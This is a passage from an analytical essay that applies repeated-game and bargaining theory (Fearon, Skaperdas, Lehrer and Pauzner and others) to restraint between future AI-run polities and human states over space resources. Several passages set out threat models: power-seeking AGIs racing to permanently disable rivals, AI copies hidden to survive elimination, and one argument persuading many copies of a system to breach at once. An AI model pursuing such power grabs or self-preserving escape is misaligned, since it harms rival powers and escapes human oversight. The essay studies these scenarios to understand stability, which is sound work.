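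Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit on cooperation assumes that errors are independent across players. If errors are independent only across groups of K players, KC replaces C in the formula. A thousand polities in ten groups of a hundred would then face the same limit as ten separate players with the same total information. Shared errors within groups therefore relax the limit, but they do not guarantee that the polities can cooperate.

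Shared AI designs could help expose a power that is only pretending to be a bad apple. The *Bad apples* result typically fails when some players' types are closely related, because others can check one player's conduct against another's. For example, a polity that claimed its AI was incapable of restraint would be hard to believe if copies of that AI were exercising restraint elsewhere.

The same similarity makes simultaneous breaches more likely. If forty of fifty powers ran copies of one system, a single argument could persuade all forty to breach at once, leaving only ten to punish them.

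## When one breach can win everything

Alarms, records and rewards for punishers matter only if the victim of a breach can still punish it. The thresholds so far have assumed that it can. A decisive breach is one that can remove this ability, such as a surprise attack that destroys the victim's forces or a seizure of resources so large that the victim can never catch up. Because the gains from such a breach last, patience no longer favours restraint.

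Suppose A can attempt a decisive breach in the game of restraint and breach. With probability p it succeeds, and A gets W in every period for ever. If it fails, A gets nothing from then on. Restraint is worth 3/(1−δ) and the attempt pW/(1−δ), so A makes the attempt if

pW > 3.

The discount factor δ drops out because both sides of the comparison are endless streams of payoffs. With W = 10, the breach is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.3, however patient the power is. If failure leads only to permanent mutual breach, which yields 1 per period, a 23% chance of success is enough.

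Patience makes a breach more likely if the fighting comes before the reward. Suppose p is 0.4 and A gets nothing during the first ten periods, whoever eventually wins. The attempt is worth more to A than restraint if 4δ¹⁰ > 3, which requires a δ above about 0.97, so a power with a δ of 0.95 stays restrained and one with a δ of 0.99 attacks.

Victory can also make the winner safer. Suppose a polity has an effective discount rate of 1% a year, of which 0.9 points come from the risk that a rival will conquer it. Under restraint, it receives a payoff of 3 a year, which is worth 300. If it eliminated the rival, its discount rate would fall to 0.1% and a payoff of 10 a year would be worth 10,000, so a 4% chance of success would justify the attempt. An AI-run polity would be in this position if it had removed every threat to its survival except its rivals.

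### War as an investment

The idea that a longer future can make war more attractive is about thirty years old. In Powell's model in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993), two states repeatedly divide their resources between arms and the things they actually want, and decide whether to attack each other. Powell identified conditions under which neither attacks. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (1996), Skaperdas and Syropoulos found that rivals in their model waste more when they value the future more, when their resources are larger or can grow faster, and when conflict is more effective. All of these conditions could hold for powers about to expand into space. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) used a two-period model to show how rivals might fight even though they could settle, because the winner enters the second period stronger.

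McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, credit Powell with the first dynamic model of this effect. They attribute the effect to two conditions: rivals cannot make binding long-term agreements about arms, and a war changes their relative strength in a way that a settlement does not.

A simple example has both features. Two powers split 10 equally each period, and each spends 2 of its 5 on arms to protect its share, leaving 3. A war would leave both with nothing for one period, after which the winner would keep all 10 forever and need no arms. Each power is equally likely to win. The average payoff is therefore 5δ from war and 3 from armed peace, so both prefer war if δ is above 0.6.

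McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction in a laboratory. Participants chose between a certain payoff from settling and a gamble on conflict, and the game continued after each round with a fixed probability. They chose conflict more often when this probability was higher, and the difference was clearest in comparison with a game that was sure to end after one round. Participants could only settle or fight, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether patient people could have agreed to stop arming.

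They also think the theory helps explain why the First World War went on after trench warfare had made a quick victory impossible. By then each side knew roughly how strong the other was, but each may have seen a chance to dominate long after the war. Similarly, the Allies in the Second World War wanted to rule out any comeback by Germany or Japan. These cases fit the theory but don't prove it, because governments also had domestic reasons to keep fighting.

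McBride and Skaperdas accept that disarmament and war can both be equilibria at the same δ. They claim that one can no longer presume that a higher δ favours peace.

### The war constraint

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models how far two rivals can limit their arms if either might attack. In each period, each state has resources of 1, chooses what share a to spend on arms, and decides whether to attack. Arms also bring influence over disputed issues worth γ in total, which equally armed states split. The winner of a war permanently controls these issues and the loser's territory, worth μ, but bears a war cost of c in every period. The parameter m measures the advantage of attacking. At m = 0.5, an attacker needs twice the defender's arms for an even chance of winning.

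Peace pays each state 1 − a + γ/2 per period. A state planning an attack would spend everything it had on arms for one period, a sacrifice that hardly matters to a very patient state. It would then win with probability m/(m+a). As δ approaches 1, neither attacks if

1 − a + γ/2 ≥ [m/(m+a)] × (1 + μ + γ − c).

Fearon calls this limit on cooperation the war constraint. Greater patience cannot remove it, because the spoils of victory last as long as the benefits of peace. The table shows what the constraint requires when γ = 0.4, μ = 0.5 and m = 0.5.

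| War cost c | Payoff from disarmed peace | Payoff from attacking a disarmed rival | Arms each side needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 20% of resources |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | no level is enough |

At c = 0.5, spending 20% on arms reduces an attacker's chance of winning to 71%. An attack then yields 1.0 on average, the same as peace. Spending more makes an attack less likely to succeed but also makes peace less valuable. Above 50%, the second effect outweighs the first and the constraint fails again. At c = 0.3, peace loses too much value before an attack becomes risky enough to deter.

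Equilibrium also requires that neither state gains by changing its arms without attacking, for example to win more of the disputed issues. The rival survives this kind of breach and can respond, so, as usual, keeping to the agreed level must be worth at least as much as the immediate gain followed by punishment. With c = 0.5, the two states could punish a departure by both spending 40% for a time. That level satisfies the war constraint but cuts each side's payoff from 1.0 to 0.8, enough to deter a sufficiently patient state.

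Patience can even tighten the war constraint. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, extends Fearon's model to states that discount the future. There, the winner starts to benefit from the loser's territory one period after the war. With the paper's payoffs, disarmed peace requires c to be at least γ/2 + δμ, a threshold that rises from 0.45 at δ = 0.5 to 0.65 at δ = 0.9.

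In Fearon's problem, each state knows exactly what the other wants. He contrasts this with the standard security dilemma, in which states arm because they are unsure of each other's aims, even though they are content with what they have. Two AI-run polities that had inspected each other's goals would therefore still face the war constraint, unless those goals ruled out conquest.

### When patience stops helping

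*The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) compares rivals who can only defeat each other with rivals who can eliminate each other. Suppose two countries compete for a resource that yields 10 each period. They choose how much to arm, see each other's choice, and then either divide the resource in proportion to their arms or fight over it. Disarmed peace gives each country 5 per period.

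First suppose that elimination is impossible. If one country buys a few weapons while the other has none, it can take the whole 10 in that period. Both countries then arm and fight in every later period, which leaves each with 2.5 on average if fighting destroys none of the resource. Disarmed peace holds when

5 ≥ 10(1−δ) + 2.5δ,

or δ ≥ 2/3. If war also destroys some of the resource, less patience is enough.

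Now suppose that in some periods the winner of a war can pay a fixed cost X to eliminate the loser for good and keep 10 per period. A country that attacks a disarmed rival in such a period is sure to win. Countries can then sustain disarmed peace only if X is at least 5/(1−δ), which is 50 at δ = 0.9, 500 at δ = 0.99 and 5,000 at δ = 0.999. For any fixed X, countries that are patient enough cannot sustain disarmed peace.

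The next table applies their formulas to a cost of 50, with a 10% chance in each period that elimination is possible.

| Discount factor δ | Best outcome the countries can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Armed peace |
| 0.67 to 0.90 | Disarmed peace |
| 0.90 to about 0.94 | Peace, but both arm whenever elimination is possible |
| Above about 0.94 | Peace until elimination first becomes possible, then war |

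Greater patience helps at first and then does harm. In the last row, the countries may get on well for years, and an observer could easily mistake this for the lasting cooperation that the folk theorems describe. When the opportunity comes, both arm heavily and fight, and only the winner enjoys disarmed peace afterwards. As δ approaches 1, each country's average payoff falls towards 2.5, half of what permanent disarmed peace would give, because they spend the other half on the final war.

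Caro-Burnett and colleagues assume that diplomacy always finds the best available equilibrium, so misunderstanding and mistrust play no part in this result. They also assume that even the smallest force is certain to defeat a disarmed country, which may make complete disarmament look more fragile than it would be in practice.

The result changes if the loser can recover, as Napoleon did when he returned from Elba. Disarmed peace becomes possible again as δ approaches 1, because the winner will eventually face a rival with a reason to punish it. If an eliminated country has a 1% chance of recovering in each period, the formulas imply that disarmed peace fails at δ = 0.99 but holds above about 0.994. A winner can expect to enjoy its victory for 100 periods, so a country will refrain from attacking only if it cares a great deal about what happens after that. Less patient countries may go through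 repeated cycles of peace, war and recovery.

An AI-run polity might be unusually hard to eliminate permanently, because it could hide copies of its governing system in distant places. To deter an attack, though, a surviving copy would also need the means to rebuild. A copy on a small probe would have little chance of challenging a winner that had spent a century using the resources of the solar system.

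### One-off costs and lasting damage

Fearon's patient states can live in peace if war is costly enough, but in the model by Caro-Burnett and colleagues, no fixed cost protects patient countries from permanent elimination. The results differ because Fearon's winner bears the cost c in every period, while the winner in the other model bears the cost X only once. Fighting in that model also destroys only part of the current period's resource, and a new supply arrives in the next period.

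A one-off loss of X lowers the average payoff per period by (1−δ)X, which approaches 0 as δ approaches 1. Lasting damage of d per period lowers the average by d at any δ. The decisive breach with W = 10 and p = 0.4 gives an average of 4, compared with 3 for restraint. A one-off loss of 50 from attempting it deters only powers with a δ below 0.98, and a loss of 1,000 deters only those below 0.999. But if victory leaves damage that reduces the winner's payoff by more than 2.5 in every period, no power will attack, however patient it is.

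Most of the damage in past wars was temporary on the scale of centuries. Suppose a war halves a power's income for 50 years, after which it recovers fully. A ruler with an effective discount rate of 20% a year would lose almost half the present value of all future income, while a polity with a rate of 0.1% would lose about 2.4%. The polity might therefore consider the war a reasonable investment, even though the ruler would consider it ruinous.

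Deterrence between very long-lived powers therefore has to depend on permanent losses. A race that used up much of the solar system's usable matter would cause such a loss. So would the destruction of people or cultures that the attacker valued for their own sake and could not replace. A long-lived polity that cared about such people or cultures would be a much safer neighbor than one that cared only about its total resources, even if both were equally patient.

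### Stakes the size of the solar system

A punished power can lose no more than it has or expects to get. For a power confined to Earth, that may be tiny compared with the prize, which includes nearly all of the Sun's energy. If a power values resources in proportion to their amount, and restraint means keeping only what it has now, almost any chance of taking the rest would be worth the risk.

Giving powers that wait a share of the prize can make a breach less attractive, because a breacher then has a share to lose and the penalty grows with the prize. Diminishing returns can also make it less attractive, because each addition to a power's resources then matters less to it than the one before. Suppose a successful breach multiplies a power's resources by a billion and a failed one leaves it with a thousandth of what it has. The table, which ignores discounting, shows the chance of success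 above which a breach is worthwhile, first for a power that values resources in proportion to their amount and then for one that values every tenfold increase equally.

| What restraint brings | Value proportional to resources | Each tenfold increase equally valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Present resources only | about one in a billion | 25% |
| A third of the prize | 33% | 96% |

In the last case, the power values a third of the prize nearly as much as the whole, and failure would be a disaster. It would continue to show restraint unless it was almost certain of winning.

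Whether an AI-run polity would get diminishing returns from more resources depends on its goals. One that wanted to protect a fixed population might need very little of the solar system. One that wanted as many copies of something as possible would value the last asteroid as much as the first. People could have goals like this too, such as creating as many happy lives as possible.

Discounting matters again if the powers have to wait for their shares. Suppose a polity that values resources in proportion to their amount expects a third of the prize after a 10,000-year moratorium. At an effective discount rate of 0.1% a year, a breach would be worthwhile if its chance of success were above about one in 66,000. At 0.005%, the chance would have to be above 20%. Doubt about the promise has a similar effect, because a power that thinks the others are only 50% likely to honour the division will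 value its share half as much.

Extremely patient powers can therefore sustain restraint even when the stakes are cosmic, but only if the reward for waiting is of the same order of magnitude as the prize. A shorter moratorium, or one that released part of each share every century, would require less patience. If the moratorium left the eventual division undecided, the powers would have much less to lose by breaking it.

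### Strong defences and slow attacks

A decisive breach is tempting when it is likely to succeed, and better defences make success less likely. In Fearon's example with a war cost of 0.3, no level of arms was enough to satisfy the war constraint at m = 0.5. If an attacker needed ten times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning (m = 0.1), each state could satisfy the constraint by spending about 4% of its resources on arms. But defensive advantage does not help a state that has no defences. An agreement that banned all weapons in space might therefore be less stable than one that let each power keep enough to protect what it had.

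Bressler and colleagues find that states do best when defence has a strong advantage, because they can then keep the peace with few arms. As attacking becomes easier, peace costs more and war becomes more likely. States fare worst when neither attack nor defence has much of an advantage, since wars are then long and destructive. Wars are shorter when attack has a very strong advantage, and they argue that a quick war that unites two states can leave them better off than an endless and expensive peace, though a peaceful federation would be better still.

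They also warn that leaders have often overestimated how likely an attack was to succeed. Austria-Hungary expected to defeat Serbia quickly in 1914, as Germany expected to defeat the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq expected to defeat Iran in 1980. A power's restraint depends on the chance of success it believes it has, so a defence that works but looks weak may fail to deter.

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein analyse a decisive attack as a race against time. They imagine two AIs with general intelligence that seek power and plan strategically. The first becomes able to act before the second and can permanently disable it unless the second prepares a defence in time. The attack succeeds if

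attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. Suppose an attack takes about 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. With a lag of 15 days, the defence is ready on day 18 and the attack fails. If the lag is 60 days, the attack comes long before the second AI can do anything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attackers will often have the advantage. In cybersecurity, for example, an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. Large investments may favour the defender, because it can eventually find and repair most of its weaknesses.

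They then let the AIs decide whether an attack is worth the risk. An attacker weighs the chance and value of victory against the consequences of failure, as A does when it compares pW with 3. If failure would leave it no worse off than peace, any chance of success is reason enough to attack. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because its attack is less likely to succeed and a rival may be about to attack it.

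Additional rivals also make total victory harder. If A has a 70% chance of defeating each rival and the outcomes are independent, it has a 34% chance of defeating three and a 24% chance of defeating four. With W = 10, the breach is worthwhile against three but not against four. By contrast, when a lone breacher can seize a shared prize once, each additional power increases the temptation. But the outcomes would hardly be independent if several rivals ran the same AI system, since one weakness could expose them all.

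Some breaches cannot happen quickly. Taking over the asteroid belt, for example, would require building mines and factories, which would then build more of both. If the other powers have a 10% chance each year of noticing such a project and can stop it once they do, a 12-year project has only a 28% chance of finishing. That is just too low to be worthwhile when W = 10. If they have a 1% chance each year of noticing, the project would have to take about 120 years to be equally unattractive. Detection works differently here than in the folk theorems, because it is useless once the project is complete, however certain the others are about who was responsible.

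A power can shorten the time it needs to attack by first building up capabilities that an agreement permits. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) studies states whose weapons accumulate from one period to the next. These states may keep building until a burst of production in a single period would no longer give either of them enough of an advantage to attack. Large existing forces can therefore protect against a rapid breakout, whereas a ban that keeps everyone's forces near zero makes a single year's production decisive. In space, existing mines and factories might have the same stabilising effect, but a moratorium would prohibit building them.

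Stopping a breach in progress also carries a risk of war. A power that sees a rival approaching a decisive advantage has reason to attack while it still can, and the more it cares about the future, the stronger that reason is. If every alarm led to such an attack, a false-alarm rate of 1% a year would mean a 63% chance of a needless war within a century. Powers would be much safer if they could respond with measures they could undo once they learned the alarm was false, such as halting launches or disabling a factory.

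## Bargaining over the terms of restraint

Before powers can keep an agreement, they have to settle what it requires and what each of them gives up. A ban on claiming asteroids might allow research stations or forbid them, and it might divide the eventual rights equally, by population or by wealth. The powers have to choose because, by the folk theorems, patient players can sustain many different arrangements. In Fearon's 2018 model of arms limits, the two states have little to bargain over because they are identical and both prefer the lowest safe level of arms.

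More patient powers can sustain a wider range of agreements, so they have more to bargain over. In the game of restraint and breach, suppose mutual restraint still yields 6 a year in total, but A and B can divide it unequally. A power that gets z a year from the agreement will keep it if δ ≥ (5−z)/4. At δ = 0.5, the only division that both would keep is 3 each. At δ = 0.82, a power would keep an agreement that gave it as little as about 1.7, and at δ = 0.99, as little as 1.04.

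### Holding out for better terms

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* models two states that first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, and then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which grim trigger enforces the deal. The bargaining is a war of attrition in which both go without an agreement until one accepts the other's preferred terms.

Suppose one deal gives A 4 a year and B 2, and the other gives A 2 and B 4. Until one side concedes, each gets 1. Both deals are enforceable if δ is at least 0.75, that is, if rΔ, the effective discount rate times the response time, is at most 0.29.

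If A gives in now, it gets 2 a year from now on. Waiting another year costs A the difference between 2 and 1. In return, B may give in during that year, which would raise A's payoff by 2 a year for ever, a prize worth 2/r today. Waiting is worthwhile if

(yearly rate at which B gives in) × 2/r ≥ 1.

In the equilibrium with the longest delays, both sides of this inequality are equal and each power gives in at a rate of r/2 a year. Either can end the contest by giving in, so the average delay is 1/r years.

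| Effective rate r | Present value of winning the better terms | Rate at which each power gives in | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 10% a year | 5 years |
| 1.5% | 133 | 0.75% a year | 67 years |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.05% a year | 1,000 years |

The ruler in the first row loses a tenth of the prize from a year of delay, while the long-lived polity in the last row loses only a two-thousandth. Delays are shorter when less is at stake. In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth only 20% more than the worse one. At r = 10%, the two sides agree within a year 63% of the time, but at r = 0.1% the average delay would be a century.

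The model also has faster equilibria, including some in which one side gives in at once. Even in the slowest one, patience does not increase the loss as the powers themselves measure it. Giving in immediately is worth an average of 2 a year, and since each power is indifferent between that and waiting, each averages 2 at every discount rate. An equal split would have given each 3. By its own standards, the polity is no worse off after a thousand years of stalemate than the ruler is after five, but the longer delay might still harm people who needed the ban in the meantime.

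Fearon also considers states that do not know how badly the other needs a deal. The better deal is now worth 1 a year and the worse one 0, while having no deal costs a state c a year, where c is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. In equilibrium a state holds out for

ln[c/(2(c−1))]/r years.

At r = 10%, a state with c = 2 gives in at once, one with c = 1.5 waits four years and one with c = 1.1 waits 17. At r = 0.1%, the last two wait about 400 and 1,700 years. A state proves that it can manage without a deal by holding out, and patient states must hold out longer because waiting hurts them less. The first state to give in does so after about 0.31/r years on average. Fearon's figure, roughly 1/r, is the average for whichever state would have given in last.

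### Trade rounds, missiles and end dates

States have no reason to bargain hard over a deal they expect to collapse, so prolonged disputes over terms should occur mainly where enforcement looks feasible. Fearon finds this pattern in trade and arms talks. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, the key concessions came only in May 1967, just before the American government's negotiating authority expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. By the time of SALT I, the 1972 arms agreement between the superpowers, satellites had made limits on missiles verifiable, and the main obstacle was agreeing on which missiles would count and how many each side could have.

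Fearon's most interesting case is the arms race of the 1950s. Both superpowers expected to face each other for decades, so in the simple repeated game they should have been able to stop. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, reasoned like someone in a war of attrition when he wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. But verification was also poor, and the scholar Matthew Evangelista concludes that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could have reached. Fearon concedes that leaders' discount rates are very hard to measure, so these cases illustrate his theory without testing it.

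Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) later tested part of this argument on a random sample of agreements on different issues, in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* Agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were short-term for other reasons. This fits the prediction that states bargain harder over terms that will last, though states may also choose open-ended treaties for the subjects that are hardest to agree on.

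### When a rival is growing stronger

Patience can prevent agreement for another reason if one side expects the other to gain strength. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested this in a laboratory using Fearon's 1995 model of preventive war. In each round, player A proposes how to divide a resource worth 1. If B refuses, each loses 0.2 and a lottery gives one of them the whole resource for all remaining rounds. A has a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.3 for 36 participants and 0.7 for another 36.

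This probability acts as δ. At 0.7, A can hold B to 0.24 a round once A has become stronger. Even if A offered B the whole resource in the first round, accepting would be worth only 1.56 in total to B, while fighting at once would be worth 2.13. At 0.3, the later rounds matter less, so B can expect 0.80 from fighting and should accept any first offer of at least 0.73.

Participants played against every other member of their session, then played them all again. The table shows how often they chose conflict in the second run by refusing the first offer.

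| First offer to B | Continuation probability 0.3 | Continuation probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 63% |
| At least 0.5 | 45% | 61% |
| At least 0.7 | 35% | 61% |

Conflict was more common when the future mattered more, and the difference was clearest for generous offers. But the theory predicts that everyone in the right-hand column would refuse, so people followed it only roughly. In the first run, the overall refusal rates were almost the same, at 55% and 54%, so the effect may depend on experience with the game.

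Tingley's B fights because A cannot commit to being generous once it is stronger, so a binding promise about later rounds would prevent the fight. In the war of attrition, by contrast, relative strength never changes, and each side holds out for better terms. Both sides already trust that the deal will hold, which is why its terms are worth a long dispute. The experiment by McBride and Skaperdas differs from both because the fight itself changes the balance of strength.

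A fast-growing AI-run polity could cause both problems. It would have reason to postpone any division of space until it was stronger, and its rivals would have reason to insist on fixing shares immediately or to attack while they could.

### Restraint before the terms are final

Powers can start restraining themselves before they finish bargaining. By July 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and still disagreed about inspections. They settled that year for a limited ban that each could verify from outside the other's territory.

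An interim arrangement also reduces the losses from waiting. If it gives A and B 1.5 a year each instead of 1, the average delay in the war of attrition doubles to 2/r, and the longer dispute cancels the whole benefit. If it gives them 2.5, which is more than the worse of the two final deals, neither power has a reason to give in and the interim arrangement can last indefinitely. For a pause in claiming space resources, this might be the best outcome, since the pause is what the powers wanted. But even a pause on all claims favours whichever power expects to be strongest when it ends.

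Another option is to let the terms expire. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats limited duration as insurance against unforeseeable events. Limited duration also makes winning the contest over terms less valuable. If each deal lasts ten years and the contest then restarts, the average delay is below ten years at any discount rate. However, the delay recurs at every renewal, so very patient powers would spend about half their time without a deal. They could avoid these gaps by keeping the old terms in force until they agreed on new ones, but then the power with the better terms would have no reason to negotiate, and the first contest would again be about permanent terms.

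Taking turns works better. If the better terms go to one power in the first decade, to the other in the second, and so on, the two have to settle only who goes first.

| Effective rate r | Average delay, permanent terms | Average delay, ten-year terms | Average delay, alternating decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 4.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 1.5% | 67 years | 9.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |

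Here the most patient powers settle fastest, because they hardly care whose turn comes first.

An equal split would be simpler still. It is a focal point, a solution that stands out enough that each side expects the other to expect it. Fearon suggests that standing institutions help states agree partly because they build up precedents that serve as focal points. But "equal" could mean equal shares per power, per person or per dollar of output, and an AI-run polity might want to count its AI systems as people. Bargaining over the definition could then become a war of attrition.

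Long delays are harmless only if the powers can still reach the same agreement at the end of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody's claims will make an agreement permanently impossible, leaving A and B with 1 a year forever. This risk makes them give in sooner, but they still lose the chance of a deal 4.5% of the time with r = 20%, and 48% of the time with r = 0.1%.

When three or more powers are bargaining, the others can threaten to go ahead without one that holds out, as France and Germany did to Britain in the talks on the Single European Act. This threat would be weaker in space, where a power left out of the agreement could claim whatever it liked.

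### Whether AI negotiators would settle faster

Some of the delay in bargaining between human states comes from domestic politics. Fearon notes that new offers can be politically difficult for leaders, who may need the support of ministries and interest groups for each one. An AI-run polity could make thousands of offers a day. In models where the two sides know each other's position and can keep making offers, they usually agree at once, whatever their discount rate. If they have private information, though, long delays can occur even when they can divide the gains in any proportion.

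Each side could reveal its reservation terms, the worst terms it would accept, but it would gain by exaggerating them. Suppose A and B are dividing 6 a year, and they report their minimums to a device that gives each side its minimum and splits the rest equally. If both truthfully report 1, each gets 3. If A claims that its minimum is 2, A gets 3.5 and B gets 2.5. The extra 0.5 a year is worth 2.5 today to a ruler with an effective rate of 20%, and 500 to a polity with a rate of 0.1%. If both exaggerate too much, they get no deal.

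Verification could stop such lies but, like arms inspections, it could also expose a power's weak points. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) propose, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, a program that discloses a player's secrets only to players whose own programs commit them to the agreed behaviour. Copies of the two AI systems might check this by reading each other's code inside a sealed box that releases only what both have agreed to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any efficient outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. They add that current AI systems lack the necessary transparency, and that players still have to choose among the efficient outcomes. Honesty alone would not settle the dispute between A and B, because they already know each other's minimum and still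 hold out.

Binding commitments could do more. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can submit a program that reads the other's code and shows restraint only if the two programs are identical. Both then get 3, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a promise of unconditional restraint would not achieve this, and revealing source code may be impractical. Sun, Crapis and colleagues (2023) point out that cryptographic commitment devices are already in use, though it is unclear how well the techniques researchers study would withstand real incentives and attacks. Such a device might automatically take a violator's deposit, but it could not recall a probe already launched.

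AI systems might not be good at judging each other's intentions. Leskelä observes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that AI systems produced by training may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, and that humans at least share an evolutionary history that adapted them to judge each other's honesty. An AI could redesign itself to be easier to read, but an inspection of its code would miss anything it had already set in motion elsewhere. Powers could jointly build a much more capable arbitrator to check their intentions, if the agreements it made possible were worth the expense.

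Commitment can also make bargaining worse. If A visibly binds itself to accept nothing below 4, B does best to take 2. B can do the same to A, so each has a reason to bind itself first. If they split equally when neither does so, this is a game of Chicken, and in its symmetric equilibrium each binds itself half the time. Both do so a quarter of the time, and then they can never reach a deal.

Leskelä expects cooperative promises to be easier to make credible than threats, because both sides must work to verify a complex commitment, and the target of a threat can refuse. B could likewise decline to inspect A's demand for 4. The exception is a threat carried out by a simple automatic mechanism that anyone can understand at a glance. A could also appoint a negotiator that sincerely wants more than A needs, just as a manager told to keep a company in the market at any cost will resist new competitors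 harder than its owners would. An honest inspection would then confirm that the negotiator is stubborn.

The two powers could use commitment more safely by holding a public lottery between the two deals, which gives each an average of 3 a year. Without a binding device, the loser could reject the result and go back to holding out, since either choice gives it 2 a year. Even if both bind themselves before the draw, the loser must be patient enough to keep a deal that gives it only 2 a year, which requires a δ of at least 0.75. A ruler with an effective rate of 20% is that patient only if rivals can respond to a breach within about 17 months. A polity with a rate of 0.1% would keep the deal even if rivals needed 288 years to respond.

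## Powers that are unequally patient

Most of the examples so far gave all the powers the same discount factor, but a patient AI-run polity might have to deal with a human government whose leaders expect to leave office within a few years. Each side then has its own condition for restraint, and an agreement on equal terms holds only if the less patient side meets its condition.

Suppose the government has an effective discount rate of 20% a year and the polity 0.2%, and that each needs about 4.6 years to detect a breach and respond. The government's δ is then 0.4 and the polity's is 0.99. In the game of restraint and breach, restraint is worth 300 to the polity and a breach only 104. The government gets 5 from restraint but about 5.7 from a breach, so it breaches. The polity can foresee this, so it breaches too, and both get 1 per period.

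The gap can be this wide only if the government's impatience comes from something that doesn't end the agreement, such as elections, because the risk of the human state collapsing would raise the polity's discount rate too.

### Paying the less patient side

The polity can offer a payment t for each period in which it sees the government keep restraint. A government that breaches gets 5 once, no payment, and 1 in every later period, so it keeps restraint if

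3 + t ≥ 5(1−δ) + δ.

At δ = 0.4 this requires a payment of 0.4. The polity is left with 2.6 per period, worth 260, far more than the 104 from a breach. It also has good reason to pay when the payment is due, because if it kept the 0.4 it would lose 1.6 in every later period.

If the polity has to pay before it knows what the government has done, the government can take the money and breach anyway. The condition becomes

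3 + t ≥ (5 + t)(1−δ) + δ,

and the payment rises to 1. The polity then keeps 2 per period, worth 200. The lower figure therefore depends on checking compliance and paying well before the period ends, even though retaliation takes the whole period. If the money comes a full period late, the government values it at only 0.4 of its face value, so it again has to be 1.

| Government's δ | Payment needed after compliance | Payment needed at the same time |
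|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |

The polity would pay up to 1.96 per period, at which point a breach would be equally attractive. The last payment in the table is higher, so the polity would breach rather than make it.

The government can exploit this willingness to pay. A government with a δ of 0.6 would keep restraint without payment, but it gains by posing as one with a δ of 0.4. The polity could not easily expose the bluff, since leaders' discount rates are very hard to measure. If the talks failed and both sides breached, the polity would lose 200 by its own reckoning and the government only 5. The more patient polity therefore pays because it values the agreement more, whether or not the government needs the payment to keep restraint.

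Unequal shares can sustain restraint, as payments can. Suppose again that n powers share a prize until one breaches alone and seizes all of it once, and that the prize is worth 1 per period. A power with share s keeps restraint if s/(1−δ) is at least 1, so its share must be at least 1−δ. The government with a δ of 0.4 needs 60% of the prize, while the polity needs only 1%. Restraint would therefore hold if the government got 60% and the polity 40%, but not if they split the prize equally.

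Since the shares cannot add up to more than 1, a workable division exists whenever the average discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n. The economist Joseph Harrington reached this result in 1989 for cartels whose members differ in patience. One very patient power can make up for one impatient partner but not always for two. If one power has a discount factor of 0.99 and two have 0.4, the average is about 0.60, below the required 0.67.

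### Early shares and late shares

Unequally patient powers can also gain in a way that equally patient powers cannot. In *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) found that two players with different discount factors can both benefit from trading payoffs across time. The impatient player takes more at the start and the patient player takes more later.

Suppose the two sides can respond to a breach within a year, and mutual restraint yields 6 a year for them to divide. The government has an effective discount rate of 20% and the polity 0.1%, so their discount factors are 0.82 and 0.999. Each side's average in the table weights early and late years by that side's own discount factor.

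| Division | Government's average | Polity's average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 each every year | 3 | 3 |
| Government 5 and polity 1 for five years, then 1.8 and 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Government 6 and polity 0 for five years, then 0 and 6 | 3.8 | 6.0 |

In the second row, the averages add up to 8, although there is never more than 6 to divide. Both sides do better than they would with an equal split because each gets more in the years it cares about most.

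The plan in the third row would not last, although it looks even better for the polity. After five years the government would gain nothing more from the agreement, but it could get at least 1 a year by breaching it. Lehrer and Pauzner proved that many such plans fail however patient the players are, even though both sides come out ahead as measured from the start. Each side must also have enough still to gain at every later date. With a one-year response time, the government's share cannot stay below about 1.7 permanently.

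*Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* describes a laboratory experiment in which people with different discount factors played repeated coordination games. Even small differences in discounting made coordination failures significantly rarer, because the less patient player was the obvious one to get the higher payoff first. When the differences were large, the impatient players usually took the higher payoff at first and the patient players took it later. Two powers that take turns getting the better terms could likewise let the less patient one go first. Fujishige and Chen (2013) add that a longer horizon generally enlarges the set of payoffs that players can reach by trading payoffs over time.

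### Folk theorems for unequal discount factors

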